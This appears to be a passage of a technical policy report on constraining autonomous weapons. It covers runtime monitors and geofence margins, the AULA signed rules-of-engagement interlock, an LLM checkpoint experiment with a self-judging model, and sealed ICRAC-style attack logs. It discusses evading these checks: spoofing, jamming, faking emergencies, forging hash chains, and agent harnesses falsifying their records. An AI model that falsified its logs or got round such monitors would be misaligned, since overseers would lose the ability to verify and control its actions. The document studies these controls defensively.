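A separate component could also manage attack permissions when control passes from one program to another. Suppose an operator permits an attack while Hivemind is in control, and Lattice takes over before the aircraft fires. If the permission is stored inside the mission software, it may be lost or, worse, become active again when Hivemind next takes control. A policy engine outside both programs could cancel every unused permission at each swap and log which program made each request. Test flights already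 record how the software behaved, but that is different from recording who authorised an attack.

These advantages shrink if the monitor relies on the supplier's software for its facts. The policy engine in the first example refused any target with a confidence score below 0.90. That threshold would give very different protection if one supplier's software were right 94 times in 100 at a score of 0.94 and another's only 80 times. The Air Force could switch suppliers without changing the engine's code, but it would have to measure how accurate the new supplier's scores were and perhaps set a new threshold.

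A new mission program may also fly closer to the limits than the last one did, triggering the fallback more often or taking the aircraft outside tested conditions. One bug in a shared monitor could also affect all 1,000 aircraft. That risk is a good reason to make the monitor very small, but not to leave the limits to each supplier.

According to public descriptions, the government owns the A-GRA interface, while flight software comes with each aircraft. The interface is therefore a convenient place for a government monitor, but its existence doesn't mean that a monitor has been installed there.

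### Areas to stay inside and areas to avoid

A keep-in area is a region that the aircraft or its weapons must not leave. A keep-out area is one they must not enter. Either can apply to the aircraft's flight or to the place where a weapon lands:

| | Limit on flight | Limit on where force lands |
|---|---|---|
| Keep-in | The drone must stay over a test range | Weapons may land only inside a marked battle area |
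| Keep-out | The drone must not enter a neutral country's airspace | No weapon may land within 500 metres of a hospital |

A keep-in area works like default deny, so it protects a hospital 50 kilometres outside the area even if the planners have never heard of it. A keep-out area protects only the places someone has marked on the map. The safest arrangement is a small keep-in area with keep-out areas inside it. Putting a time limit on the keep-in area also fits the US directive's requirement that attacks be bounded in time and area.

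A geofence, the usual name for a software boundary on flight, does not protect people on the ground from a drone's weapons, because it restricts only where the drone flies. A drone can stay inside its permitted airspace and fire a missile that lands tens of kilometres outside it. It can also fly over a hospital without harming anyone.

A drone's response to crossing a geofence depends on the monitor's fallback. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German project on low-altitude cargo drones in which the monitor ends the flight when a drone crosses the geofence, so that it comes down before reaching a populated area. This is reasonable for a light cargo drone over empty land. An armed drone would come down with its missiles on board, and an enemy might capture them, so turning back is usually better.

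Two monitors sometimes require opposite maneuvers. In a narrow valley along a border, turning away from the border may send the aircraft into a mountain. ASTM requires an arbitrator that picks one fallback when monitors conflict. NASA engineers built a system that combined ground-collision avoidance, a geofence and forced landing, with rules for when to put safety before the mission and human life before the aircraft. In formation flight, two drones may also collide as they turn back from the same boundary.

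### How wide the margin has to be

An aircraft can't stop at a line, so the monitor must act some distance before it. ASTM requires designers to account for every delay between the sensor reading and the completed recovery, but leaves the numbers to them. For an aircraft flying straight at a straight boundary, the margin is

*M* = *e* + *vt* + *r*,

where *e* is the largest position error, *v* the speed over the ground, *t* the delay before the fallback acts, and *r* the distance the aircraft still travels forwards while turning away. In a level turn at bank angle *φ*, *r* = *v*²/(*g* tan *φ*), with *g* = 9.81 metres per second squared.

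The distances in the table are in metres and are based on a position error of 30 metres, a delay of 2 seconds and a bank angle of 60 degrees.

| Speed | Position error | Travelled before the fallback acts | Travelled during the turn | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s | 30 | 100 | 147 | 277 |
| 100 m/s | 30 | 200 | 589 | 819 |
| 250 m/s | 30 | 500 | 3,678 | 4,208 |

At jet speed, the position error and the delay add up to 530 metres. If a designer allowed only for these, the aircraft would fly more than 3 kilometres past the boundary. The turn adds the most distance because its size grows with the square of the speed. A harder turn would take much less room, but the aircraft must be able to perform the fallback turn with a full load of weapons.

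Such margins can use up most of a small area. If the 20-by-10-kilometre rectangle in the first example limited where the aircraft could fly instead of what it could target, a margin of 4.2 kilometres on every side would leave about 18 of its 200 square kilometres. A better monitor would recalculate the margin from the aircraft's heading, since a jet flying parallel to the boundary needs much less room. ASTM allows such moving thresholds but warns that they can be imprecise and may need an extra margin.

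A small keep-out area is easier, because the aircraft only has to pass beside it. Adding the position error to the 500-metre circle around the hospital gives a radius *R* of 530 metres. A jet heading for the centre must begin its turn √(*R*² + 2*Rr*), or about 2,040 metres, away from it. The delay adds another 500 metres, so the monitor has to act about 2.5 kilometres from the hospital.

The margin for a weapon's landing point must instead cover the error in the target's position, the distance by which the weapon may miss, and the reach of the explosion. In the invented data for Arkin's convoy demonstration, the 500-pound bomb could harm civilians up to 2,000 feet (about 610 metres) away. A rule that checks only whether the target is 500 metres from the hospital would therefore permit an attack that could injure the patients. If the two errors add 40 metres, the margin would be about 650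 metres for the bomb but only 46 metres for the Hellfire missile, which has a radius of 20 feet. The exclusion distance should depend on the weapon used or be set for the largest weapon on board.

No fixed margin is enough if a weapon's guidance fails. The engine would have to calculate everywhere the weapon might fall from a given release point and block the release if the hospital lay inside that area.

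### When satellite positioning fails or the map is old

Both kinds of limit depend on knowing where the aircraft is. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, but the aircraft can usually detect that this is happening. Spoofing replaces the signals with false ones that give a believable but wrong position. The input manager in F3269 offers some protection because it compares measurements. If the satellite position jumps half a kilometre in a second and the motion sensors recorded no such movement, at least one of the measurements is wrong. Spoofing that shifts the position slowly is harder to detect.

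If satellite navigation is jammed, an aircraft can fall back on inertial navigation, which adds up its movements since the last reliable position. The error grows with time. A drift of one nautical mile an hour, plausible for good aircraft equipment, adds about 31 metres a minute, so after half an hour the original 30-metre error has become about 956 metres. This affects the limit on force much more than the limit on flight. The jet's margin at a straight boundary grows only from 4.2 to 5.1 kilometres, but the engine would have to reject targets that appear to be within 1,456 metres of the hospital to be sure of keeping the 500-metre limit.

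The safe response also differs between weapons and flight. The engine can refuse to fire a weapon once the possible error exceeds a set limit, but an aircraft in flight can't stay safe by doing nothing. It might climb above the highest ground in the region, where an error in horizontal position can't lead it into a hillside, and head back the way it came while its inertial position is still accurate.

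An enemy who learns that the drones won't fire when jammed can use jamming to disarm them. A commander might sensibly accept wider margins over open sea, where there is little to hit by mistake, but require that jammed drones not fire at all near a town.

An old map is more dangerous than jamming in one respect, because nothing on the aircraft reveals the problem. The position is accurate and every check works, but the list is missing a school that became a shelter last week. Terrain databases rarely go out of date this way, which is one reason the success of Auto GCAS is little evidence of how well an engine would protect hospitals. Each list of protected places needs a date, and the engine should block attacks once the list has expired. Any commander should be able to add a shelter at once, but removing one should require a fresh survey and a senior signature. The aircraft should keep enforcing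 the old list's exclusions while it waits for a new one.

### Limits on flight, but not on the choice of target

The published monitors govern movement. F3269 bounds an aircraft's behaviour, Auto GCAS keeps it from hitting the ground, and the German and NASA systems keep it inside an area or bring it down. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, a June 2026 paper on cars, also addresses movement, but adds a check on whether a high-level command would still let the vehicle avoid restricted regions and finish its route.

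No public account of the CCA flights describes a runtime monitor that governs the choice of target. The Lieber Institute reports that developers are building monitors aligned with F3269 into their mission software, but names no product that has one. Bailey (2026) reports in *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates AI Controlled Fighter Intercept* that testers also tried "enhanced autonomy safety rules" on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that AI software can fly. On the public evidence, an operator's decision limits what a CCA attacks, though a classified programme could have gone further.

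The coverage rule in F3269 helps explain why targeting is harder. In flight, it is fairly easy to detect that the ground is close, but hard to find a manoeuvre that always works. In an attack on a ground target, the system can hold fire at any point before release, but it is hard to detect that the target is wrong, as with the bus labelled as a radar.

Some types of target could be checked independently of the software that identified them. For example, a separate receiver could confirm that a supposed air-defence radar is transmitting on a known military frequency. The radar's crew could defeat the check by switching the radar off, but this would result in a missed target rather than an attack on a civilian vehicle such as a bus. A truck gives off no comparable signal, so a second check would have to use another image classifier, which might make the same mistake.

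## The AULA proposal: rules of engagement as signed, executable instruments

The monitors on US drones check where an aircraft is going but not who gave it permission to attack. The Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which Natasha Blycha and six co-authors set out in November 2026, is built around that permission. Their paper, *Law at the Speed of AI*, deals mainly with software agents that trade and sign contracts for companies, but its defence chapter applies the same design to military systems. Officers would sign rules of engagement and mission plans in a form that software can execute, and a component attached to each system would check every action against them. The paper leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. Most of its seven authors work for a company that has applied for patents on the architecture.

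### Registering the system and signing its rules

The armed force first enters the system in a registry. The entry holds a cryptographic commitment to the system's identity and the state of its software, so a later change to either creates a mismatch. International law requires a legal review of every new weapon, and AULA ties that review to the registered state. If someone later retrains the software, the next check reveals the mismatch, and the system can lose its authority. An aircraft that changes mission software in flight, as the YFQ-44A did, would presumably need an entry for each program.

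A planner then writes the mission plan in the usual format of a military order and pairs paragraphs with programmable clauses. Each clause gives a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice it requires. The officer whose approval military procedure already requires gives it as a digital signature, and the record names that officer. *Law at the Speed of AI* calls the result a "smart legal instrument".

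The code can differ in meaning from the text beside it. In the paper's example, the text requires an agent to act "as a good agent", while the code makes it call home five times a day for instructions on buying cinema tickets. In a weapon, a paragraph about sparing civilians could accompany code that bars strikes within 500 metres of each listed hospital. This answers part of Sharkey's objection to Arkin, because nobody has to define "civilian" in code.

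It also creates a gap, because the code governs during the mission but the text prevails in a later legal dispute unless the instrument provides otherwise. A drone could therefore get permission for an attack that the text of its order forbids, and the officer who signed both would have to answer for it. Before signing, that officer should see what the code permits in a set of sample cases, including some that the planner did not choose.

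Officers can pass authority down the chain of command, but each step can only narrow it. A brigade commander who may authorise attacks on radars but not on bridges cannot give a subordinate, or a drone in a swarm, permission to attack a bridge. Two allies can record each country's restrictions in a shared instrument, and both countries' systems then apply them.

### Four verdicts

The "legal interlock" combines a policy engine with an enforcement point. It first confirms that the system asking to act is the registered one, then returns one of four verdicts:

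| Verdict | What happens |
|---|---|
| Allow | The act goes ahead |
| Deny | The interlock blocks the act |
| Escalate | A named person decides |
| Forward | The "control plane", a server that holds the current instruments, decides |

When the interlock escalates a decision to a person, they receive a specification of the proposed act. If they approve, the interlock carries out only that act. This avoids a weakness of the Patriot standby arrangement, in which making a launcher ready released whatever shot the system had already selected.

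Under AULA's general rules, the system refers any act outside its recorded mandate to a person instead of refusing it. That suits an agent that buys supplies, but for a weapon it is weaker than refusing by default, because a commander can approve an attack outside the limits and the approval then counts as an amendment. The defence chapter lets planners choose whether to deny an engagement outside the rules or refer it to a person. A ban on attacking hospitals would be a hard exclusion only if the clause denied such attacks outright and nobody could send the drone a new version of the clause during the mission.

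People who receive too many requests start approving them by reflex, so the instrument can cap the rate of escalation. If requests come too fast, it narrows the system's scope or brings in a second approver. The authors admit that they can trace a careless approval to the person who gave it but cannot prevent it. They also expect to train a model on past human decisions. The model could tighten a verdict, for example by changing an allow to a deny, but never loosen one.

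### A rescue drone in the mountains

The paper's worked example is a fictional exercise called Operation ACME VIGIL, in which the defence force of "State A" flies an autonomous search-and-rescue drone in alpine terrain. The signed plan has six programmable clauses. Four of them, PC-E1 to PC-E4, are "edge" clauses for the drone, and two, PC-C1 and PC-C2, are "cloud" clauses for the control plane. The mission runs as follows:

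1. Before launch, the control plane sends the four edge clauses to a dedicated chip in the drone.
2. In flight, the chip tests each manoeuvre against these clauses and refuses any that falls outside them.
3. The mountains cut the radio link. The chip goes on applying the clauses, and the drone's authority lapses when it reaches the limits in the plan.
4. When the link returns, the drone sends back a record of each verdict, and the control plane runs the two cloud clauses against these records.
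5. If someone has revoked the mission in the meantime, the drone learns of it in the next message and stops acting under the plan.

While the drone is out of contact, the cloud clauses can only detect a breach after it has happened. A planner therefore has to use the chip for any rule that must prevent harm, and such a rule can use only what the drone can sense or carry with it.

A chip that can refuse manoeuvres needs a tested fallback, as ASTM's runtime monitors do. So does revocation, which the AULA proposal describes as a "hardware stop". In an aircraft, the stop would have to end the mission while leaving the flight controls working.

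The example limits movement, as the monitors on US aircraft do. It does not show how a clause would restrict the choice of a target. Under AULA, the interlock does reject intelligence or sensor data altered since registration, but this check would not catch a wrong label from the targeting software.

### Withdrawing authority

Revocation can follow a breach of the rules, the expiry of an instrument, an order from the responsible officer or an unauthorised software update. Revoking a permission also cancels every permission derived from it, so a single order can disarm a whole swarm. If a complete stop would do harm, an instrument can provide for a narrower scope instead. The system records when the authority legally ended and when the machine stopped.

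Those two times can be far apart when the link is down. Suppose a plan gives a drone authority for two hours and the link fails after ten minutes. A recall sent just afterwards may have no effect for another 110 minutes. AULA addresses this with a "call-home clause", which ends the drone's authority if it has been out of contact for too long. A ten-minute limit would shorten the gap to ten minutes, but it would also let an enemy disarm the drone by jamming it for that long.

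In business, banks and suppliers provide a second barrier against a revoked agent, because they check its credentials and refuse to deal with it. A missile's target cannot refuse, so a weapon's limits depend entirely on the hardware between the software and the firing circuit. The AULA proposal says its threat model still has to cover acts with no "governed counterparty", and nearly every attack on an enemy is such an act. The credentials are more useful between friendly systems, which could ignore orders from a captured drone once they learned of its revocation.

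### Consent from several officers

A "conjunction clause" makes a class of engagement depend on several interlocks that different people administer. For attacks on bridges, an armed force might require one interlock run by the commander and another run by a legal officer. Each interlock holds a share of a cryptographic credential and releases it only after returning its own allow verdict. The attack can proceed only when enough shares are combined.

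*Law at the Speed of AI* compares this with a bronze tally from the ancient Chinese state of Qin. A commander had to match his half with the ruler's half before mobilising fifty or more armoured troops.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir devised a standard way to make such shares using a straight line. Suppose the secret credential is 7 and the line is *y* = 7 + 3*x*. Three officers' interlocks receive the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points determine the line, and its height at *x* = 0 is the secret. A single point is consistent with every possible secret, so someone who breaks into one interlock learns nothing useful. Real schemes do the same with very large numbers and modular arithmetic.

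A compromised interlock can therefore wrongly release its own share, but it cannot produce another officer's share. The number of shares required also affects how often the officers can give consent. The next table assumes that an attacker has a 1 in 100 chance of controlling each interlock, that each interlock is reachable 90 per cent of the time, and that all these events are independent.

| Shares required | Chance that an attacker can authorise force | Chance that officers can give consent |
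|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 2 of 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 81% |
| 2 of 3 | About 3 in 10,000 | 97% |
| 3 of 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 73% |

On these invented figures, requiring two of three shares is safer and more dependable than relying on one officer. Loading all the shares onto the drone before launch would solve the lost-link problem, but anyone who broke into the drone would then have all of them.

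As with Anderson's reference monitor, the protection fails if anything can close the firing circuit without passing the check. Each credential should also cover only one attack. The AULA proposal acknowledges that it has yet to state the hardware assumptions on which trust in an interlock depends.

A deeper problem is that an interlock "consents" by applying clauses that people approved beforehand, so a legal officer who signed on Monday may "consent" to an attack on Friday without knowing about it. The second interlock therefore protects against tampering but, like the second Patriot battery, does little about a mistake that both interlocks share. To get a fresh judgement, the clause has to escalate to the officer each time, with information from another source.

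The Qin tally had an exception for emergencies announced by beacon fire. AULA's version could include a similar exception, but an attacker would then only need to fake an emergency to bypass the tally.

### Rules for a program and rules for a model

AULA accepts two kinds of clause. A deterministic clause, such as "No attack after 16:00", uses fixed logic, so the same input always gives the same result. A semantic clause contains a standard that requires interpretation, such as whether a vehicle's behaviour shows hostile intent. The instrument names the evaluator, which can be a person, a particular model or a combination.

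By default, the evaluator's finding informs the verdict without deciding it, though the instrument can give it more weight. Planners can also combine the two kinds of clause. If an attack satisfies the fixed rules on area, time and class but the evaluator finds it inconsistent with the order's text, the interlock would escalate it. This is a sensible use of a model, because its mistakes can cause a delay or a missed warning but cannot override a ban. Under the AULA proposal, a semantic evaluator may inform the commander and the legal officer about distinction and proportionality, but the judgement remains theirs.

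AULA is meant to let investigators replay each allow or deny verdict from the record. For a semantic clause, the replay starts from the model's recorded finding, so it can confirm that the verdict followed from the finding, but not that the finding was right or that the model would reach it again.

Fixed logic is much easier to check. *AEROS* (2026), a paper on software for robots, describes a test with 1,800 requests, including invalid ones such as an attempt to use a forbidden knife. The rule-based check blocked every invalid request and allowed every valid one, taking less than 0.01 milliseconds per request. According to the paper, this result follows from how the rules are defined, so the test only confirms that the programmers implemented them correctly. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz criticize policy engines but grant that they are deterministic and easy to audit.

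### Language models under written rules of engagement

*A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on rules that a model must judge. It describes the checkpoint prototype with the JudgeLLM component. The team simulated drones, ground vehicles and robots guarding a checkpoint with four gates, under 30 written rules. Ten were rules of engagement, ten covered workflow and ten covered what each type of machine could do.

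When a command arrives, a search program picks the three rules whose wording is most similar to it. A language model receives the command, these rules and the state of the machines, and writes a list of orders. JudgeLLM checks the orders before they go out and later checks whether the machines carried them out. JudgeLLM is the same language model with a different prompt, so it is likely to miss the same errors. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites research showing that language models recognise their own output and score it more favourably. Under AULA, an instrument could require the learned component that oversees an agent to use a different model from the agent.

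Solanki and colleagues gave the same ten commands to four small open models on a desktop computer without a graphics processor. Their main measure, "hybrid" success, is JudgeLLM's own verdict on the mission and tolerates small deviations. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Type of command | Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine control | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
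| Unknown vehicle | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Restoring coverage | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Several events at once | 100 | 75 | 100 | 0 |
| Conflict with policy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

These percentages fit groups of two, one, two, four and one commands. If so, Gemma succeeded on all 10 commands, Mistral on 9, Llama on 8 and Qwen on 2. Under a strict measure, which required every action to be exactly right and every rule to hold, Gemma still scored 100 per cent and Llama's score fell from 80 to 70 per cent.

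Ten commands is a very small sample. Even if they were chosen at random from what operators might ask, ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The row for conflicts with policy is probably based on one command, "Send all assets to the east gate immediately", which would leave the other gates unguarded. No command asked for lethal force, so the experiment did not directly test the first rule of engagement, which forbids it unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent.

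The reported error rates are hard to reconcile with the success rates. Qwen had a precision of 1.00, so every mission classed as a success was a real one. Its recall was 0.78, so 78 per cent of real successes were classed as successes. With ten missions or fewer, that can only mean seven out of nine real successes, yet Qwen's success rate amounts to two. Gemma's combined score for precision and recall was 0.95, which implies at least one error despite its perfect record. Unless these figures come from additional runs, we can learn little from them about how often the judging model was wrong.

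The search for relevant rules is a more serious weakness for a weapon. It compares words and letters, and the alert "An unknown vehicle is approaching the west gate" shares only the word "is" with the rule against lethal force. In the proposal's example, the search returned three other rules for a similar alert. A model could therefore decide how to treat the vehicle without being given the most important rule. A fixed-logic engine avoids this by running every rule on every request.

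All four models date from 2023 or 2024 and are far weaker than those available now. A current model would probably handle all ten commands, and 30 rules are few enough to put in every prompt. But a higher score on ten commands would not show how the model would interpret a rule in an untested situation, or when an enemy is trying to mislead it. Solanki and colleagues warn of malicious commands and tampering with the stored rules.

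### Delay

The simulated missions took an average of 4.17 seconds with Gemma and 6.79 with Qwen, from the command to confirmation that the machines had finished. The models' computation took up most of that time. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers 1.0 to 1.7 kilometres in that time. The delay hardly matters at a checkpoint and would perhaps be acceptable to a Patriot crew with a minute to decide, but it is too long for a ship's last-second missile defence. Better hardware would shorten it considerably.

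AULA addresses the problem of speed by having people make their decisions in advance, so that the interlock can apply them at once. This is convincing for fixed clauses, given the times in *AEROS*. But semantic clauses bring back the model's delay, and collecting shares from several officers adds time for radio messages and perhaps for human thought. AULA has no published measurements yet of how much delay the interlock adds.

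### Errors in the drafting

Two of the checkpoint's workflow rules show how easily a drafter can leave a question open. One is "Maintain at least one asset assigned to each gate at all times", and the other is "Do not redeploy all assets unless a confirmed threat requires it". The rules are literally consistent, because the second does not permit anything. But most readers would take it to mean that a confirmed threat justifies redeploying every asset, which would break the first rule. A programmer has to settle the question before the mission, but if a model interprets the rules, its output may reflect a different reading each time.

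*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), which proposes similar controls for robots, suggests that specialists write the rules or derive them from safety standards. It recommends checking the rules with formal consistency proofs, simulated attacks and a gradual relaxation of limits as confidence grows. The two gate rules would pass a consistency proof if encoded literally. Simulation is more likely to expose the problem if a test includes a confirmed threat at one gate.

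The AULA paper concedes that bad drafting can do more harm than it prevents, and that a clause doesn't constrain anything its drafter forgot. It proposes a library of tested clauses, legal review of each instrument and regular audits, and it expects lawyers to need new skills. An evaluator working alongside the fixed clauses could also catch some omissions. These measures are reasonable, but a commander planning a mission overnight will have much less time for review than two companies negotiating a contract.

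### The missing field tests

Neither project has published a trial on military hardware. Solanki and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation leaves out much of the sensor noise, communication delay and hostile interference of a real deployment, and plan to use physical robots next. The AULA proposal describes its statements about preventing failures "by construction" as design claims that still need a formal specification and a threat model.

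The AULA proposal's closest evidence comes from Flinders University in Australia, where Ben Kereopa-Yorke and Rodrigo Praino put a layer of fixed rules around four leading language models that answered questions for government. Across about 12,600 scored responses, the layer improved every model. This supports keeping rules outside the model, but the researchers limit their recommendations to single answers and exclude systems that act on their own.

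A simulation of AULA is running on a supercomputer, and the results will be reported separately. It compares the harm AI agents cause under AULA and under existing controls, and measures how the difference depends on the share of participants who register. For weapons, a more useful trial would have attackers take over one officer's interlock, jam the link to another and feed both a false target, then count how many wrongful attacks still went through.

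## The ICRAC proposal: sealed records of who ordered each attack

AULA's records would let an armed force check its own machines, but a foreign government would have to trust that nobody had edited the records. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed that each state keep detailed records of its attacks and give an international body only a short code for each record. If the state later produced an edited record, the code would not match it. The two physicists wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts that seeks limits on military robots.

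### Checking attacks instead of software

The treaty Gubrud and Altmann proposed would ban weapons that select and attack targets on their own. It would still allow remotely operated weapons, including some that find and track targets but wait for a person's order. The difference between a legal weapon and a banned one might then be a single software setting. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, makes the same point about drones with machine vision, whose code determines whether the decision is left to a person. Gubrud and Altmann considered it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous option, and they expected states to reject a search of the software as far too intrusive.

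ICRAC proposed checking attacks afterwards. For each attack, the state would have to be able to show that a person chose the target and gave the order, under a commander accountable for it. Some defences against incoming missiles and shells could fire automatically, but only under human supervision and when people could not react in time. These defences would also need records.

The scheme has no policy engine, so it cannot stop a wrongful attack. It can only make one harder to hide.

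### What the state keeps and what it hands over

The record of an attack would contain the video and other data on the operator's screen, a second video of the operator's hands and console, the commands that the console received, and codes identifying the operator and the commander. Physical keys might hold these codes. Both people would have to guard their keys at all times, and the weapon would not work without them. The keys would be stronger evidence of identity than the typed name in Arkin's responsibility advisor.

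The state stores this record itself. A device on the console calculates a code from the record, called a hash, and adds the time of the attack order. Gubrud and Altmann call the hash and its time stamp a "use of force identifier". They call the device a "glass box" because its hardware and software are open to inspection. Inspectors from the treaty body visit periodically to copy the identifiers and check that the boxes work.

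A second glass box on the weapon detects the launch and logs its time. The console also sends this box the identifier by radio, which shows that the weapon was in contact with that console. An order given before the launch could have caused it. The check needs accurate clocks, because if an order precedes a launch by 0.2 seconds and the clocks differ by 0.5 seconds, a lawful attack can look autonomous. Even if the order came first, that does not prove it specified the target the weapon hit.

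An inquiry would start from evidence that a particular attack was autonomous. The treaty body would ask the state for its record of the attack, calculate the record's hash and compare it with the identifier in the treaty body's archive. If the two matched, the state could then reveal selected details to the investigators. A mismatch would mean that someone had changed the record since the attack.

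The proposal does not specify what happens if a state loses the record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), which adapts methods from professional auditing, would treat the question of who ordered the attack as undecidable and report the loss as a separate failure. A treaty should probably be stricter, because otherwise a state's easiest defence would be to lose the record.

### A four-entry log, worked by hand

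A hash function turns any file into a short number called a digest. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing even one character should give a different one. A tamper-evident log chains these digests together. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces this method to Haber and Stornetta, who used it to time-stamp documents.

A toy hash function shows how the chain works. It multiplies the previous digest by 7, adds a number that stands for the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. The log below covers one attack by the radar-hunting drone from the first example.

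| Entry | Content | Calculation | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Authorisation | A brigade commander permits attacks on radars until 16:00 | 0 × 7 + 1600 = 1600 | 600 |
| 2. Rule set in force | Version 11 | 600 × 7 + 11 = 4211 | 211 |
| 3. Verdict | Allow, at 14:32 | 211 × 7 + 1432 = 2909 | 909 |
| 4. Release | One missile, at 14:33 | 909 × 7 + 1433 = 7796 | 796 |

Suppose headquarters had ordered every drone to load version 12 of the rules that morning, but this drone still had version 11. After a complaint about the attack, someone changes entry 2 to "Version 12". An investigator recalculates the digest, 600 × 7 + 12 = 4212, keeps the last three digits, and gets 212 where the log has 211. The mismatch shows that entry 2 was changed.

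A more careful forger would also replace the last three digests with 212, 916 and 845, which would make the log consistent again. But if an outside party had received the final digest on the day of the attack, its copy would be 796, not 845, and the mismatch would reveal the forgery. The outside copy would also expose the deletion of entry 4.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested these cases on a log of 10,000 entries from a simulated AI agent. The chain alone caught edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions tried, but missed those at the last entry. It never detected a fork, in which the owner keeps two consistent versions of the log for different readers. With digests posted on a public blockchain, the system caught every attack.

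The toy function is too weak for real use. If the forger also changes the time of the verdict from 14:32 to 14:25, the third digest returns to 909 and the last to 796, so even the outside copy matches. Cryptographers design real functions, such as SHA-256, so that nobody can find a second change that cancels out the first.

### What a signature adds

Anyone can calculate a hash, so it does not establish who approved an entry. A digital signature is stronger evidence because making one requires the signer's secret key. Everyone else has a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them.

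Real RSA keys are hundreds of digits long, but the method can be shown with a secret key of 7, a public key of 3 and the number 33, which both sides use. To sign a digest of 4, the commander's device calculates 4⁷ = 16,384 and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, anyone can calculate 16³ = 4,096 and divide by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the digest, so the signature is valid.

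Signing each authorisation with the commander's key would improve on the identity codes in the 2013 proposal, because a signature, unlike a code, cannot be copied from one record into another and remain valid. The signature proves only that somebody used the key, so the video of the operator's hands would help to show who was at the console.

### Unaltered, complete and true

A log can pass all these checks and still mislead an investigator, because it needs three separate properties and cryptography secures only the first.

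| Property | Example of a failure | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Someone changes version 11 to version 12 | The chain and the outside copy |
| Complete | The drone fires twice but logs one release | A log or count that somebody else keeps |
| True | The log describes a bus as a radar | Independent evidence about the target |

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the gap in *Hearsay*, using software that runs AI coding agents and records what they do. They made one such program falsify its record as it ran, leaving out a reply from the AI model in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. All 28 records passed the hash chain's check because nobody had changed them after the program wrote them.

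Records can also be incomplete without any deception. In 19 of 28 runs, another widely used program, which Dai and colleagues ran as released, left out actions that the model had requested. Logging systems can also lose entries when they are overloaded. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) found that existing systems lost 31 to 98 per cent of their entries in stress tests, while their own system, Nitro, lost almost none.

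A better seal cannot show that a log is complete. If one drone fires once and another fires twice but never logs the second shot, both logs can contain the same single release. An investigator who sees only the logs has to reach the same conclusion about both drones, so the logs cannot prove that either is complete. Zhao formalizes this argument and uses it to show that one attack with no match in a complete list of orders disproves the claim that a person ordered every attack, while supporting the claim requires evidence that no attack went unrecorded.

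That evidence has to come from a second source. Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger of the messages between the program and the model. In one test, the ledger exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. For a drone, the glass box on the weapon could be the second source if it had its own launch sensor instead of relying on a signal from the weapon. Counting missiles is even simpler. If a drone takes off with four missiles and lands with two, but its log shows only one release, the log is missing a release.

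A complete record may still be false. In 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and shot it down. A perfect log would have recorded that classification, and the seal would have preserved the error. Investigators needed the wreckage to find out what the Patriot missile had hit.

### What sealing costs

Keeping such records takes little computing power. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that runs AI agents on hardware that shields them from the company operating the servers. A policy engine outside the agent checks each call the agent makes to a tool or another agent. Omega records the agent's actions and the engine's decisions in a tamper-evident log, and returns the relevant entries to the user with the result.

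Each policy check took 39.8 milliseconds, less than 2.5 per cent of the 1.67 seconds the model took per request. Producing signed evidence of the input and output added about 200 milliseconds. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers about 10 metres during the check and 50 metres while the system produces the evidence.

Bodea and colleagues do not time the log separately, but other measurements suggest it accounts for little of this. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, recording an event typically took 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. At that rate, the four entries in the example would take about 0.2 milliseconds, in which the aircraft moves 5 centimetres. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), all the checks on a request, mostly of signatures, took about 174 microseconds on a laptop. None of these systems ran on a weapon, and the ICRAC record would also include video, which takes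 much more storage.

### Keeping military secrets

States will object that such records reveal how they fight. Gubrud and Altmann reply that a thief who broke into the treaty body's archive would find only gibberish. That is true of the digest of a long video, which nobody could guess, but short facts are easier to guess. If a state sealed only a target's position, to the nearest 100 metres within the 20-by-10-kilometre rectangle, there would be 20,000 possible positions. A thief with a laptop could hash them all in a moment and see which one matched the digest.

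The time stamps show when a state attacked and how often. Inspectors could collect them months later, when they would be less useful to an enemy. To hide this pattern, a glass box could also issue a seal every minute, whether or not there had been an attack.

Because a single digest covers the whole record, the state cannot prove to an inquiry that two seconds of video are genuine without handing over the rest of the record.

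Perry (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, describes a system that addresses both the guessing and the disclosure problems well. A country keeps a chained record of each warhead, with fields such as location, operation and personnel. It adds secret random data to every field before hashing it, which prevents guessing. It then combines the hashes in pairs until one remains, and sends that one to the other country. If the other country later asks where a warhead was, the owner reveals that field, its random data and the few other hashes needed to recalculate the final one, while the remaining fields stay secret. A state under investigation for an attack could reveal the time of the order and the officer's identity in the same way, without revealing the sensor video.

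Perry also addresses distrust of the mathematics. The United States and Russia each suspect that the other's hash function might have a hidden weakness, so the system calculates both and puts the results side by side. A forger would have to defeat both functions, but a leak in either one could expose the data.

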